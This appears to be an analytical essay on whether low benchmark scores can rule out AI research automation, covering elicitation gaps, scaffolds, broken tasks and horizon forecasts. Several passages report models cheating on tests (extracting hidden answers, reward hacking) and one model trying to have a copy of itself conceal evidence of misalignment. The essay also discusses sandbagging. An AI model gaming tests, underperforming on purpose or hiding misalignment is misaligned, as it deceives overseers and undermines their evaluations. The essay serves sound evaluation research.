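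But Anthropic had to use its judgement to choose the tasks and the weights, and it describes the line between weak and strong performance as subjective. A scaled-down project may also leave out what makes the full project hard. Anthropic's account of the suite gives no scores for human researchers, although Goemans and colleagues consider such baselines essential for placing a cut-off. A company could choose tasks and weights that keep its models below the cut-off. There is no sign that Anthropic did so, since it fixed the cut-off in advance and then reported that Opus 4.5 had passed it by 0.004.

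Averaging can also hide large differences between a model's scores on different tasks. Suppose a model scores zero on tasks that carry a tenth of the weight and 0.7 on the rest. Its average is 0.63, so the test doesn't rule out full automation, even if the tasks it failed are indispensable. This error is safe because the model then gets closer scrutiny. It would be dangerous to clear a model that scores perfectly on 55% of the suite and zero on the rest. Its average of 0.55 would rule out full automation, but it could still take over more than half of the tested work.

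Few skills are strictly indispensable to automated research, as Anthropic's first suite shows. Anthropic says each task in the suite tests a "specific crucial skill" for speeding up progress. One task is to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, for an unfamiliar programming language. Opus 4.6 passed about 66% of the complex tests on this task, well below the 90% cut-off and slightly fewer than Opus 4.5. If automated research required this skill, that result alone would have ruled it out. Anthropic instead concluded that the suite as a whole was at or near saturation and no longer useful for ruling anything out. This was the right decision, because many good AI researchers have never written a compiler.

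### Ways around a missing skill

A system could do badly on a benchmark that tests whether it can reproduce research papers, but still be very good at automated search. It would propose thousands of designs, run a program that scores each one, keep the best and vary them. It wouldn't need to understand an incomplete description of someone else's method or decide whether a surprising result is real. This search might find faster training code or a more efficient model design.

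There is some evidence that a model can have one of these abilities without the other. On its best attempt at one optimisation task, Opus 4.6 made a piece of code run 427 times faster, and Anthropic estimates that even a 300-fold gain would take an expert about 40 hours. But Anthropic also found that the model failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Opus 4.6 wasn't weak at research tasks in general, so it is only a mild example. Search also needs a quick and reliable way to score each design. It is much easier to score a program's speed this way than to score whether a change that helps a small model will also help a large one. A low replication score is therefore better evidence against a complete automated researcher than against a system that speeds up the parts of research with checkable answers.

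People can also get a lot of work out of many weak agents. Suppose an agent succeeds at 30% of tasks that take a researcher an eight-hour day, which would be a low score on most tests. The researcher could run ten agents on the same task and check their results until one is good. If the attempts are independent, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, and the researcher needs a little over three checks on average. At ten minutes a check, a day's work takes about half an hour of the researcher's time. At three hours a check, it takes nearly ten hours, and the researcher would do better to work alone. Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the 97%. Whether weak agents can speed up research therefore depends heavily on how long it takes to check their work, which the benchmark score doesn't measure. Several of the 18 staff whom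 Anthropic surveyed about Opus 4.5 were already managing more than one session at a time.

A person can also supply the one skill that a model lacks. Some of the staff surveyed about Opus 4.6 thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level research, and sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day "with some human handholding". The benefit depends on how much of the work is left for people. If they still do a share *h* at their usual speed, and the model does the rest *k* times faster than they would, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of

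1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

If a fraction *h* of research work requires a skill the model lacks, the model can't speed up research by more than a factor of 1/*h*, however fast it does the rest. The limit is twofold if the skill accounts for half of the work and tenfold if it accounts for a tenth. A model can therefore entirely lack a skill that is strictly necessary for research and still speed research up greatly.

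If the threshold is full automation, the original rule-out holds in all three cases, because people still do part of the work or the system does only part of the research. The cases are a problem if a developer also concludes that AI research won't get much faster.

### Acceleration without full automation

Anthropic drew roughly that conclusion in its February 2026 risk report, arguing that the risk was low for the time being because Opus 4.6 was not at, or very close to, the point of fully automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that ruling out full automation does not rule out dramatic acceleration. AI systems might take over all of the execution, including engineering, running experiments and analyzing results, while people still decided the overall direction. METR thinks this could produce "massive increases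 in the rate of AI progress" and the same dangers that Anthropic fears from full automation. METR agreed, on other evidence, that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low.

One reply is that human direction would slow the research down. People would need time to understand the results before choosing what to do next, and compute would still be scarce. This could make the speed-up much smaller than METR imagines, but some speed-up would remain. A developer would have to estimate its size, which a test of full automation doesn't measure.

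Later evidence from inside Anthropic supports the objection. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. They found that since October 2025 the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Yet people still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

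These figures are uncertain. Infobae reports that METR's wider range for the acceleration is 1.3 to 3 times, and that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The assessment also gives some support to the reply about bottlenecks. In informal polls, staff with the most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, but if they are even roughly right, most of the gain in individual productivity did not become faster progress.

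Anthropic has since decided that it has met its threshold for the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to able to replace its research staff. Anthropic has not published enough of its forecasts for outsiders to judge the decision. Still, the company that knows the evidence best believes that progress can double, largely because of AI, while its models remain far from replacing its researchers. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still held that AI models could not build their successors without human intervention, according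 to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

### Which thresholds a low score can address

A low score is most useful for showing that a model falls short of a threshold about replacing people. Anthropic's former AI R&D-4 is the best case, because its second test suite consisted of work that the replaced researcher would have had to do. The same score would be even stronger evidence that a model can't replace the entire research staff, the first case in the July 2026 policy, because a model that can't do most of an entry-level researcher's tasks can't do the whole staff's work.

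Thresholds about the pace of progress are harder to rule out, especially when the speed-up is small. By the formula above, people can still be doing half of the work when research labour becomes twice as productive, a fifth when it becomes five times as productive, and a tenth when it becomes ten times as productive. A missing skill is therefore more reassuring about METR's tenfold speed-up of researchers, or OpenAI's fivefold speed-up of progress, than about Anthropic's doubling. These shares are only a rough guide for the two companies' thresholds, because progress may rise more slowly than productivity, and because a system that searches in ways people can't does more than speed up their work.

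A very low score could still rule out all of these, since a model that fails at almost every research task is unlikely to help anyone much. For a model with middling scores, evaluators would have to measure how much faster researchers work with it. Goemans and colleagues include experiments with human users in their template for a similar reason, although they warn that such studies are expensive and hard to do well.

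*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a capability threshold should be reasonably easy to measure and correspond closely to the threat, and that experts should agree on whether a model has crossed it. The replacement of an entry-level researcher is easier to measure than the pace of progress, but the pace corresponds more closely to the danger. To rule out its current threshold, Anthropic would have to rule out both the replacement of its researchers and a doubling of the pace, and a low score on research tasks will usually address only the replacement of researchers.

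## Whether the score shows the most the model can do

The second premise of the rule-out is that the model, tested at its best, scored below the cut-off. To check this, evaluators must estimate the elicitation gap. The gap can arise because the scaffold suits the model badly, or because the evaluators allow too little compute or too few attempts. The model may refuse the task, lack fine-tuning that would improve it, or do badly on purpose. A broken task or a harsh scoring rule can also turn a success into a failure.

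### The same model with two scaffolds

In one test, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to speed up a kernel, a small, specialised program that carries out the basic calculations in training and running AI models. The model's best result, the 427-fold speed-up described earlier, came with an experimental scaffold. With Anthropic's standard scaffold, its best was 190-fold. Anthropic estimates that a 200-fold speed-up represents about 8 hours of expert work and a 300-fold speed-up about 40 hours.

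Suppose Anthropic had set the cut-off at 300, so that a lower score would rule out the ability to do a week of expert work on kernels. Opus 4.6 would have scored below the cut-off with the standard scaffold and far above it with the experimental one. Anyone who tested it only with the standard scaffold would have wrongly ruled out that ability. Anthropic's actual cut-off was 100, which the model passed even with the standard scaffold, so Anthropic didn't make this mistake. It took the difference between the two results as a sign that current tools were limiting the model's performance.

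An evaluator who had only the standard scaffold could have avoided the error by allowing for a better one. If *s* is the measured score and *f* is the factor by which better elicitation could plausibly raise it, the rule-out holds only if

*s* × *f* < T

In the kernel test, *f* is 427/190, or about 2.25. With a cut-off of 300, the measured score would have to be below 300/2.25, or about 133, so 190 is too high. This is the earlier condition, *s* + *g* < T, with the gap written as a multiple of the score. A multiple suits speed-ups, which have no upper limit. For percentages, adding points is safer, since multiplying 50% by 2.25 gives an impossible 112.5%.

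The factor also depends on the units. A speedup of 190 is equivalent to just under 8 hours of expert time and a speedup of 427 to more than 40 hours, so the two results differ by a factor of 2.25 in speed but more than five in hours. Evaluators need the larger factor if the cut-off is in hours.

One experiment can't establish that 2.25 is large enough. Both results are the best of several runs, so they depend partly on luck, and a third scaffold might do better. To choose a plausible factor, evaluators need to know how large the gap has been on other tests.

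### How much the scaffold matters

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published paper and asks it to run the code and answer questions about the results. In late 2025 its maintainers reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with their own scaffold, CORE-Agent. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that the same model scored 78% when Nicholas Carlini then ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. After the maintainers regraded eight tasks and dropped one that nobody could reproduce any more, the score was 95%, 2.26 times the original score.

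Claude Code wasn't better for every model. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with CORE-Agent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports similar reversals on a corrected version of the benchmark with 39 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% with CORE-Agent and 94.9% with Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Opus 4.6 scored 100% with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Claude Code, though the difference is only three tasks and the model's reasoning settings also differed. An evaluator who chose CORE-Agent because Opus 4.6 got a perfect score with it would have missed nearly half of what GPT-5.4 could do.

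The maintainers aren't sure why this happens. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well with Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may help weak models and hinder strong ones. Either way, evaluators can't assume a scaffold that worked for the last model will work for the next.

Reading the agents' logs can show why a score is low. Nadgir and colleagues sorted 56 failures by cause. With the CORE-Agent scaffold, 14 of 26 failures came from using the wrong metric or calculation, which might reflect a weakness at research. With another scaffold, OpenCode, 15 of 20 came from running out of time or from trouble with the software that the paper's code needed. Failures like these are much weaker evidence that a model can't do research, because a better set-up might prevent them.

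### Compute and repeated attempts

A model reads and writes text in small units called tokens, and most tests stop it after a fixed number. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues studied how much this limit matters in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). The team, mostly from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested three successive models each from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, and reused data from two cybersecurity tests. On the five main benchmarks, they allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per run, ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, it summarised its earlier work and continued. The model could also submit up to 999 answers.

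Scores kept rising well beyond the usual budget limits in mathematics, in command-line tasks and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. Other benchmarks improved less. Newer models usually got further with large budgets, solving harder problems and doing so more reliably. A fixed limit may therefore understate each generation's ability by more than the last's, so evaluators can't safely assume that a small gap measured on one model will stay small for its successor. None of the benchmarks tests AI research directly. But the methods were deliberately simple, and McFadyen and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound on what elicitation can achieve.

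In early 2025, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* showed that a benchmark score in AI research can understate what models can do. It revisited KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write faster kernels. Originally, the best solutions from several models gave an average speed-up of 1.05. METR gave three of the same models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, better prompts and a scaffold that ran eight attempts in parallel and built new attempts on the faster solutions. With up to 300 attempts per problem, the average speed-up rose to 1.81. The project took about four weeks of an engineer's time. Results were still improving after 200 to 300 attempts, so these models could probably have exceeded 1.81.

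How many attempts evaluators should allow depends on whether anyone can easily identify the best one. A program can time 300 kernels and keep the fastest, so the best of 300 is a fair measure of what a developer would get. If a model writes 300 research papers and nobody can tell which is right without weeks of checking, the best of 300 exaggerates how useful the model is. In a related comparison, McFadyen and colleagues either told models whether each submission was correct or told them nothing. The feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam and a software benchmark, where models could use it to guide further search. Evaluators who want to rule out automated research should give the model whatever feedback the developer's own researchers could give it.

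More compute doesn't always help. In some of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 kept working after it had a good solution and introduced bugs. More time would not fix this unless the evaluators also kept its earlier versions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents that had six days to work on open research questions. The researchers thought that more time would have produced a longer paper with the same central limitations. A low score on open-ended research may therefore be stronger evidence of a real inability than a low score on kernels. However, two-thirds of the people they surveyed said that the scaffold might explain a failed run. The researchers were also judging what would have happened, and nobody has measured the gap between the agents' scores and the most they can do.

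### Refusals and fine-tuning

A model that refuses a task gets the same zero as a model that can't do it. Developers can deal with this by testing versions without the training that makes a model refuse. Anthropic tested several such versions of Opus 4.6 and used the highest scores from all the versions it tested in its final assessment. Outside evaluators often have only the public model, which developers may restrict in the field the evaluators want to test. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Anthropic deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. A low score from a restricted model is weak evidence about an unrestricted one that the company might use internally, where it could speed up the company's research.

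Fine-tuning can also raise scores a lot. METR trained GPT-4o on 1,200 of the best kernels its agents had written for easier problems, then tested it on new, harder ones. This modest amount of training closed almost all of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini, a newer model, although METR warns that the sample was small.

GPT-4o learned from solutions that better models had written, so the test measured what it could do after that training. A developer that wants faster kernels can do the same training, so a claim that the model can't speed up the developer's research has to allow for it. The distinction between existing and taught abilities does matter for some purposes.

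### How large a factor to allow

| Test | What changed | Lower result | Higher result | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Anthropic's kernel test | Scaffold | 190× | 427× | 2.25 |
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | Scaffold | 42% | 78% | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | Scaffold and corrected grading | 42% | 95% | 2.26 |
| GPT-5.4, corrected CORE-Bench | Scaffold | 51.3% | 94.9% | 1.85 |
| Three older models, KernelBench | Scaffold, prompts and attempts | 1.05× | 1.81× | 1.72 |

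These factors are fairly close together, but they don't justify allowing a factor of about two on every test. The CORE-Bench scores had little room to rise further, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's score on software flaws, discussed earlier, rose from 5% to 71%, a factor of 14. The KernelBench factor is 1.72 when comparing speeds, but METR describes the improvement as 15 times higher because it compares the gains of 81% and 5%. On the other hand, published factors are biased upward because people are more likely to write about a large gap than a small one. A factor of 2.25 is a reasonable starting point for a test like the kernel one, with a larger factor if evaluators have put little work into elicitation.

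Anthropic also tried to estimate the remaining gap by asking 16 of its staff whether three months of better scaffolding and tools would probably let Opus 4.6 replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had disagreed with the majority, and found that each had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as none out of 16. People who use a model every day are well placed to judge what it lacks, and some of the five had given answers that seemed inconsistent. But Anthropic describes no similar follow-up with the other eleven, some of whom might have changed their minds too.

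### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would have to recognise the test, have some reason to hide its ability, and hide it consistently over many attempts. An elicitation factor does not protect against sandbagging, because the model could score low enough to pass whatever factor evaluators use. Evaluators need a separate argument that the model is trying.

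Some recent models meet at least the first condition. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and observed that the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI also reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. The model's known misconduct in METR's tests was cheating to get higher scores, and none of this evidence shows that it underperformed on purpose.

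METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so overt, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. It would worry more if later models behaved much better, because they might only have learned to avoid detection. METR says that a traditional pre-release test can't settle this, because finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Fine-tuning on good solutions may help by training the model to show the ability in question, but it requires solutions at the level that evaluators want to rule out. Such training matters most for narrow skills, which are easier to hide than general research ability, as Redwood Research pointed out.

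### Broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code, and hidden tests check the result. Anthropic used 45 of the hardest problems, each likely to take an engineer over an hour, to test whether a model had reached its easier checkpoint, which covers software tasks of two to eight hours. A model had to average more than 22.5 problems solved, or half the set, over ten trials, and Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24.

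The same model passed most of the harder tests in Anthropic's first research suite, although this result, taken at face value, would have ruled out automated research as well. In one of those tests, the model made the training code for a small language model run 34 times faster, compared with 4 times for the expert solution that set the cut-off. Either those tests require less general software skill than Anthropic assumed, or the score on the 45 problems understated what the model could do. Anthropic did not use the low score to rule anything out, and it had already met the requirements attached to the checkpoint.

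Later in the same month, an audit gave some reason to think the problems themselves were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests required a detail that a good solution didn't need, such as a function name the problem never mentioned. Others checked for features missing from the problem description.

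Nobody has published how many of the flawed problems are among Anthropic's 45. OpenAI chose its problems based on o3's failures, while Anthropic chose its problems based on how long they would take, so flaws may be rarer in Anthropic's set. But if even three of the 45 were impossible and Anthropic removed them, the same 21.24 successes would be 50.6% of the remaining 42, just above the cut-off. OpenAI also found signs that models had seen some problems during training, which would make their scores too high.

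Broken tasks limit the highest score a model can get. The flawed problems in the audit make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. If the cut-off had been 90%, every model would have fallen below it, however capable it was. A METR post by one of the main contributors to its time-horizon research describes an extreme case. If 2% of tasks are broken, no model can score above 98%, so the estimated task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time would be zero for every model.

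Checking a benchmark once isn't enough. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove flawed problems from an earlier set, and three experts reviewed each problem. In the audit, OpenAI recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are also broken and acknowledges that such flaws can distort safety cases.

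Many errors in a benchmark become apparent only when models are good enough to reach them. The best agents scored around 20% on CORE-Bench when it was new, and its maintainers didn't foresee that stronger agents would find valid solutions that the grading rejected. Nadgir and colleagues later found 15 tasks with errors and 20 that agents could solve by a shortcut. Shortcuts make scores too high, so they are more of a problem for ruling a danger in than for ruling it out.

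### How to count cheating

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better result. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

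| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

All three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is about 24 times the lowest. If a developer had set a cut-off of 40 hours, only the first estimate would have been below it, and the top of its confidence interval would have been at the cut-off.

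METR's standard method makes sense for measuring how often a model does the work as instructed. It can be misleading for a rule-out, because a model that cheats may also be able to do the task honestly. Counting the cheating as a success can overstate the model's ability, because copying a hidden answer doesn't show that it can do days of software engineering.

Evaluators who leave these tasks out acknowledge this, but they lose evidence where there is already little. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. The upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times its lower end. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in late 2025, METR could still give a range of 75 to 350 minutes. A better solution is to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Clearer instructions might also help, since METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models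 cheat.

METR considered none of the three estimates robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, because the long-term trend and other scores that OpenAI had shared suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference is reasonable, but the time horizon contributed little to it, and outsiders can't check the scores that OpenAI shared privately.

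### What a credible rule-out should report

A developer that rules out AI research automation should publish enough for others to estimate the elicitation gap themselves:

- The score with each scaffold it tried, including the tools that its own researchers use.
- How the score changed with more compute and more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting this in place of a single figure. If the score was still rising when the test stopped, the developer should estimate how much further it would have gone.
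- Which version of the model it tested, how often that version refused, and whether the company has a less restricted one.
- What fine-tuning it tried, with what data and compute, and how much the score improved.
- How much staff time and money it spent on elicitation. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that this effort should reflect the resources of the people who might cause harm. For AI research, that means the company's own staff.
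- Why the model failed, based on a reading of its logs, and how many of the tasks were broken.
- The score under each reasonable way of counting cheating and other doubtful results.
- Its reasons for thinking that the model was not underperforming on purpose.
- The elicitation factor it allowed for, the evidence behind that number, and whether the score multiplied by it is still below the cut-off.

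## How long a low score remains valid

A benchmark score describes one model, run with one set of tools, on one date. A claim that AI research automation is still out of reach has to cover a longer period and more than one model. In the months after a test, people build better scaffolds, and the developer may train the model further. The developer may also have a stronger model that only its own staff can use. So an AI system could pass the cut-off before anyone tests again.

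When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it stated that the model "does not reach High capability on AI self-improvement", where High is a level in OpenAI's safety framework. That statement covers only one model, whereas METR tested the same model and tried to draw a conclusion that would cover whatever OpenAI might develop over the next six months. This required a forecast as well as a score.

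Three months earlier, METR had made a looser claim about GPT-5, that "further incremental development" was unlikely to lead to AI research automation. It defined incremental as an improvement no greater than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. But nobody knows how large an improvement is until the next model exists, so the claim gave no date for the next test. METR came to prefer a fixed period because it avoids this circularity.

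### The test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR had about two weeks to test the model. It received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes (95% confidence interval: 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes), compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR considered the improvement in line with the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. The new result fell between the values predicted by seven-month and four-month doubling times.

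METR then looked for ways in which it might be badly underestimating the model:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Allowing 32 million tokens per attempt, METR's largest budget so far | Only modest gains beyond 5 million |
| Using OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Horizon below 1 hour |
| Using a simple scaffold that condenses long runs | Probably worse than METR's usual scaffold |
| Leaving out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
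| Counting reward hacks as successes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Leaving out the faulty tasks and counting reward hacks | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

Reward hacks are attempts that succeed only by cheating. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14 of those. The scaffold comparison was rough because METR could not use exactly the same tasks each time.

METR also had the model attempt two software projects that would each take a skilled programmer over 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had. METR looked for deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts that included the model's reasoning. It found no sign of underperformance that was deliberate, but acknowledged having no great way to rule it out.

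METR concluded that none of these checks would change its view of the risk. That is fair for the central estimates, which stay within a few hours. But the interval for the most generous count, in the last row of the table, runs from 2 to 17.4 hours, and its upper end is higher than the worst case that METR later forecast for the following April. METR had reasons to discount this count, because the cheating was unambiguous and METR had looked for faulty tasks only among the model's failures. Even so, much of the safety margin depended on the scoring rules.

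### What OpenAI vouched for

Some of the assessment depended on facts that only OpenAI knew. METR had introduced a checklist of questions for this purpose with GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) credits OpenAI's answers with increasing its confidence that the results were not misleading. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI gave METR these assurances:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
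- The abilities that METR measured fitted the trend in effective training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results. It had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools that it knew would drastically improve performance.
- OpenAI was not relying on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it handle security-critical functions without some human oversight.

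OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind METR's forecast. METR did not independently verify any of these statements and assumed they were true. An outside evaluator would have struggled to test most of them, but a company has an interest in a finding of low risk.

The assurances also cover only what the developer knew when it gave them. OpenAI could promise in November that it had shared every important technique it knew of, but its staff might discover another in January. For a claim that covers six months, the developer would need to promise to report such discoveries as they happened.

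METR said the public should not treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. According to METR, OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions. A year later, Anthropic said it would give six METR staff "employee-like" access, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Staff with that access could check assurances like OpenAI's, but the company still decides whether to grant it.

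### Forecasting the next six months

To set an upper limit on what OpenAI might soon have, METR proceeded in three steps:

1. It resampled its data many times. Each sample gave a plausible horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models.
2. It moved the starting point back by 60 days, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use two months before the release.
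3. It projected each sample forward and, for each future date, took the value that 97.5% of the samples stayed below.

This gave a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other extrapolations from the same data would stay below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its conservative limit.

A simpler calculation gives similar numbers. Counting from 60 days before the release, there are about seven months until late April. A horizon that began at 2 hours 42 minutes and doubled every four months would reach about 9 hours in that time. If it began at the top of the confidence interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, it would reach 19.6 hours. The 20-hour limit therefore roughly covers the case where the model was much better than it looked and the company also kept to the faster trend.

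METR argued that a 20-hour horizon would still be safe. An agent with that horizon would fail more than half of the tasks that take an expert over 20 hours, such as rebuilding a video game by interacting with it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about a quarter as long, so it would often fail at a day's work. METR also expected agents to do worse in practice than on its tests. Agents that could solve hour-long coding problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. In METR's study of experienced open-source developers in early 2025, AI tools gave little or no productivity benefit, although the best agents already had horizons of about an hour.

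METR judged that agents this unreliable could not automate enough engineering to speed researchers up tenfold. This judgment is weak where it assumes that agents would keep performing worse in practice than on tests, because the evidence for that came from older agents. METR has also published a warning from a main author on its time-horizon research that estimating a research speed-up from a time horizon requires detailed records of how people spend their time when working with AI.

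### What happened to the forecast

In January 2026, before the forecast period ended, METR replaced its task suite with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. The old suite had too few long tasks. Even an imaginary agent that matched the best agent on every task would have had a horizon of only about 10 hours on it, less than the worst-case forecast. When METR (2026) combined the new results with old ones for the earliest models, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the horizons of individual models changed. On the new suite, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of nearly four hours. If the forecast rose in proportion, the worst case would be nearly 20 hours instead of 13 hours 25 minutes.

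OpenAI's next models stayed well below both figures. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, had a horizon of about 5.9 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and GPT-5.3-Codex was similar in February. In June, after the forecast had expired, METR's standard method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, though other ways of counting its cheating gave far higher results.

Anthropic's models came closer to the limit. METR first estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 14.5 hours, which was already above the worst case for April. In March it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the estimate to 12 hours. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* noted at the same time that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so it is unknown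 whether this model's horizon was below 20 hours.

| Model | Developer | 50% time horizon | Original worst case, 13 h 25 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | About 5.9 hours | Below |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | About 12 hours | Slightly below |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Anthropic | At least 16 hours | Above |

The forecast was only for OpenAI, and it held for OpenAI's public models. It would have been too low for the industry as a whole, at least before adjusting for the new suite. The public results don't show whether OpenAI was using a better model internally, which METR wanted the forecast to cover.

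*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated METR's time horizon series on 20 November 2026. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. If METR's earlier horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes had doubled every four months until Astra's release in September, it would have reached about 14 hours. The new tasks may account for part of the difference between 14 and 40 hours. Still, 40 hours is twice the level that METR defended as safe in 2025, so nobody can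 reuse that argument for today's best models.

METR's assumption that practice lags behind tests has held up better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in March 2026 and 46% in October. A tenfold speed-up that spring is hard to reconcile with agents failing most such tasks in March. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that its agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and that benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer. The measurements are OpenAI's own, and Naam had to adjust them for ambiguous or impossible requests, but a gap that large would remain even after large corrections.

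### How fast a margin shrinks

A safety margin is the distance between what a model can do now and the cut-off. For time horizons it is natural to express it as a multiple. If the cut-off is *M* times the current horizon, and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the margin lasts for

*d* × log₂ *M* months

A fourfold margin lasts for two doublings, which is eight months if the horizon doubles every four months. That pace is realistic, since METR reports sixfold growth in the nine months after March 2025, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

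| Margin | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 4 times | 14 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 8 times | 21 months | 12 months | 6 months |

Doubling the margin keeps a low score valid for only one more doubling time. Evaluators who halve their cut-off to be cautious therefore have to retest one doubling time sooner, which is four months at the middle growth rate.

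The margin must also allow for poor elicitation. If the claim has to cover *t* months, the earlier condition, *s* × *f* < T, becomes

*s* × *f* × 2^(*t*/*d*) < T

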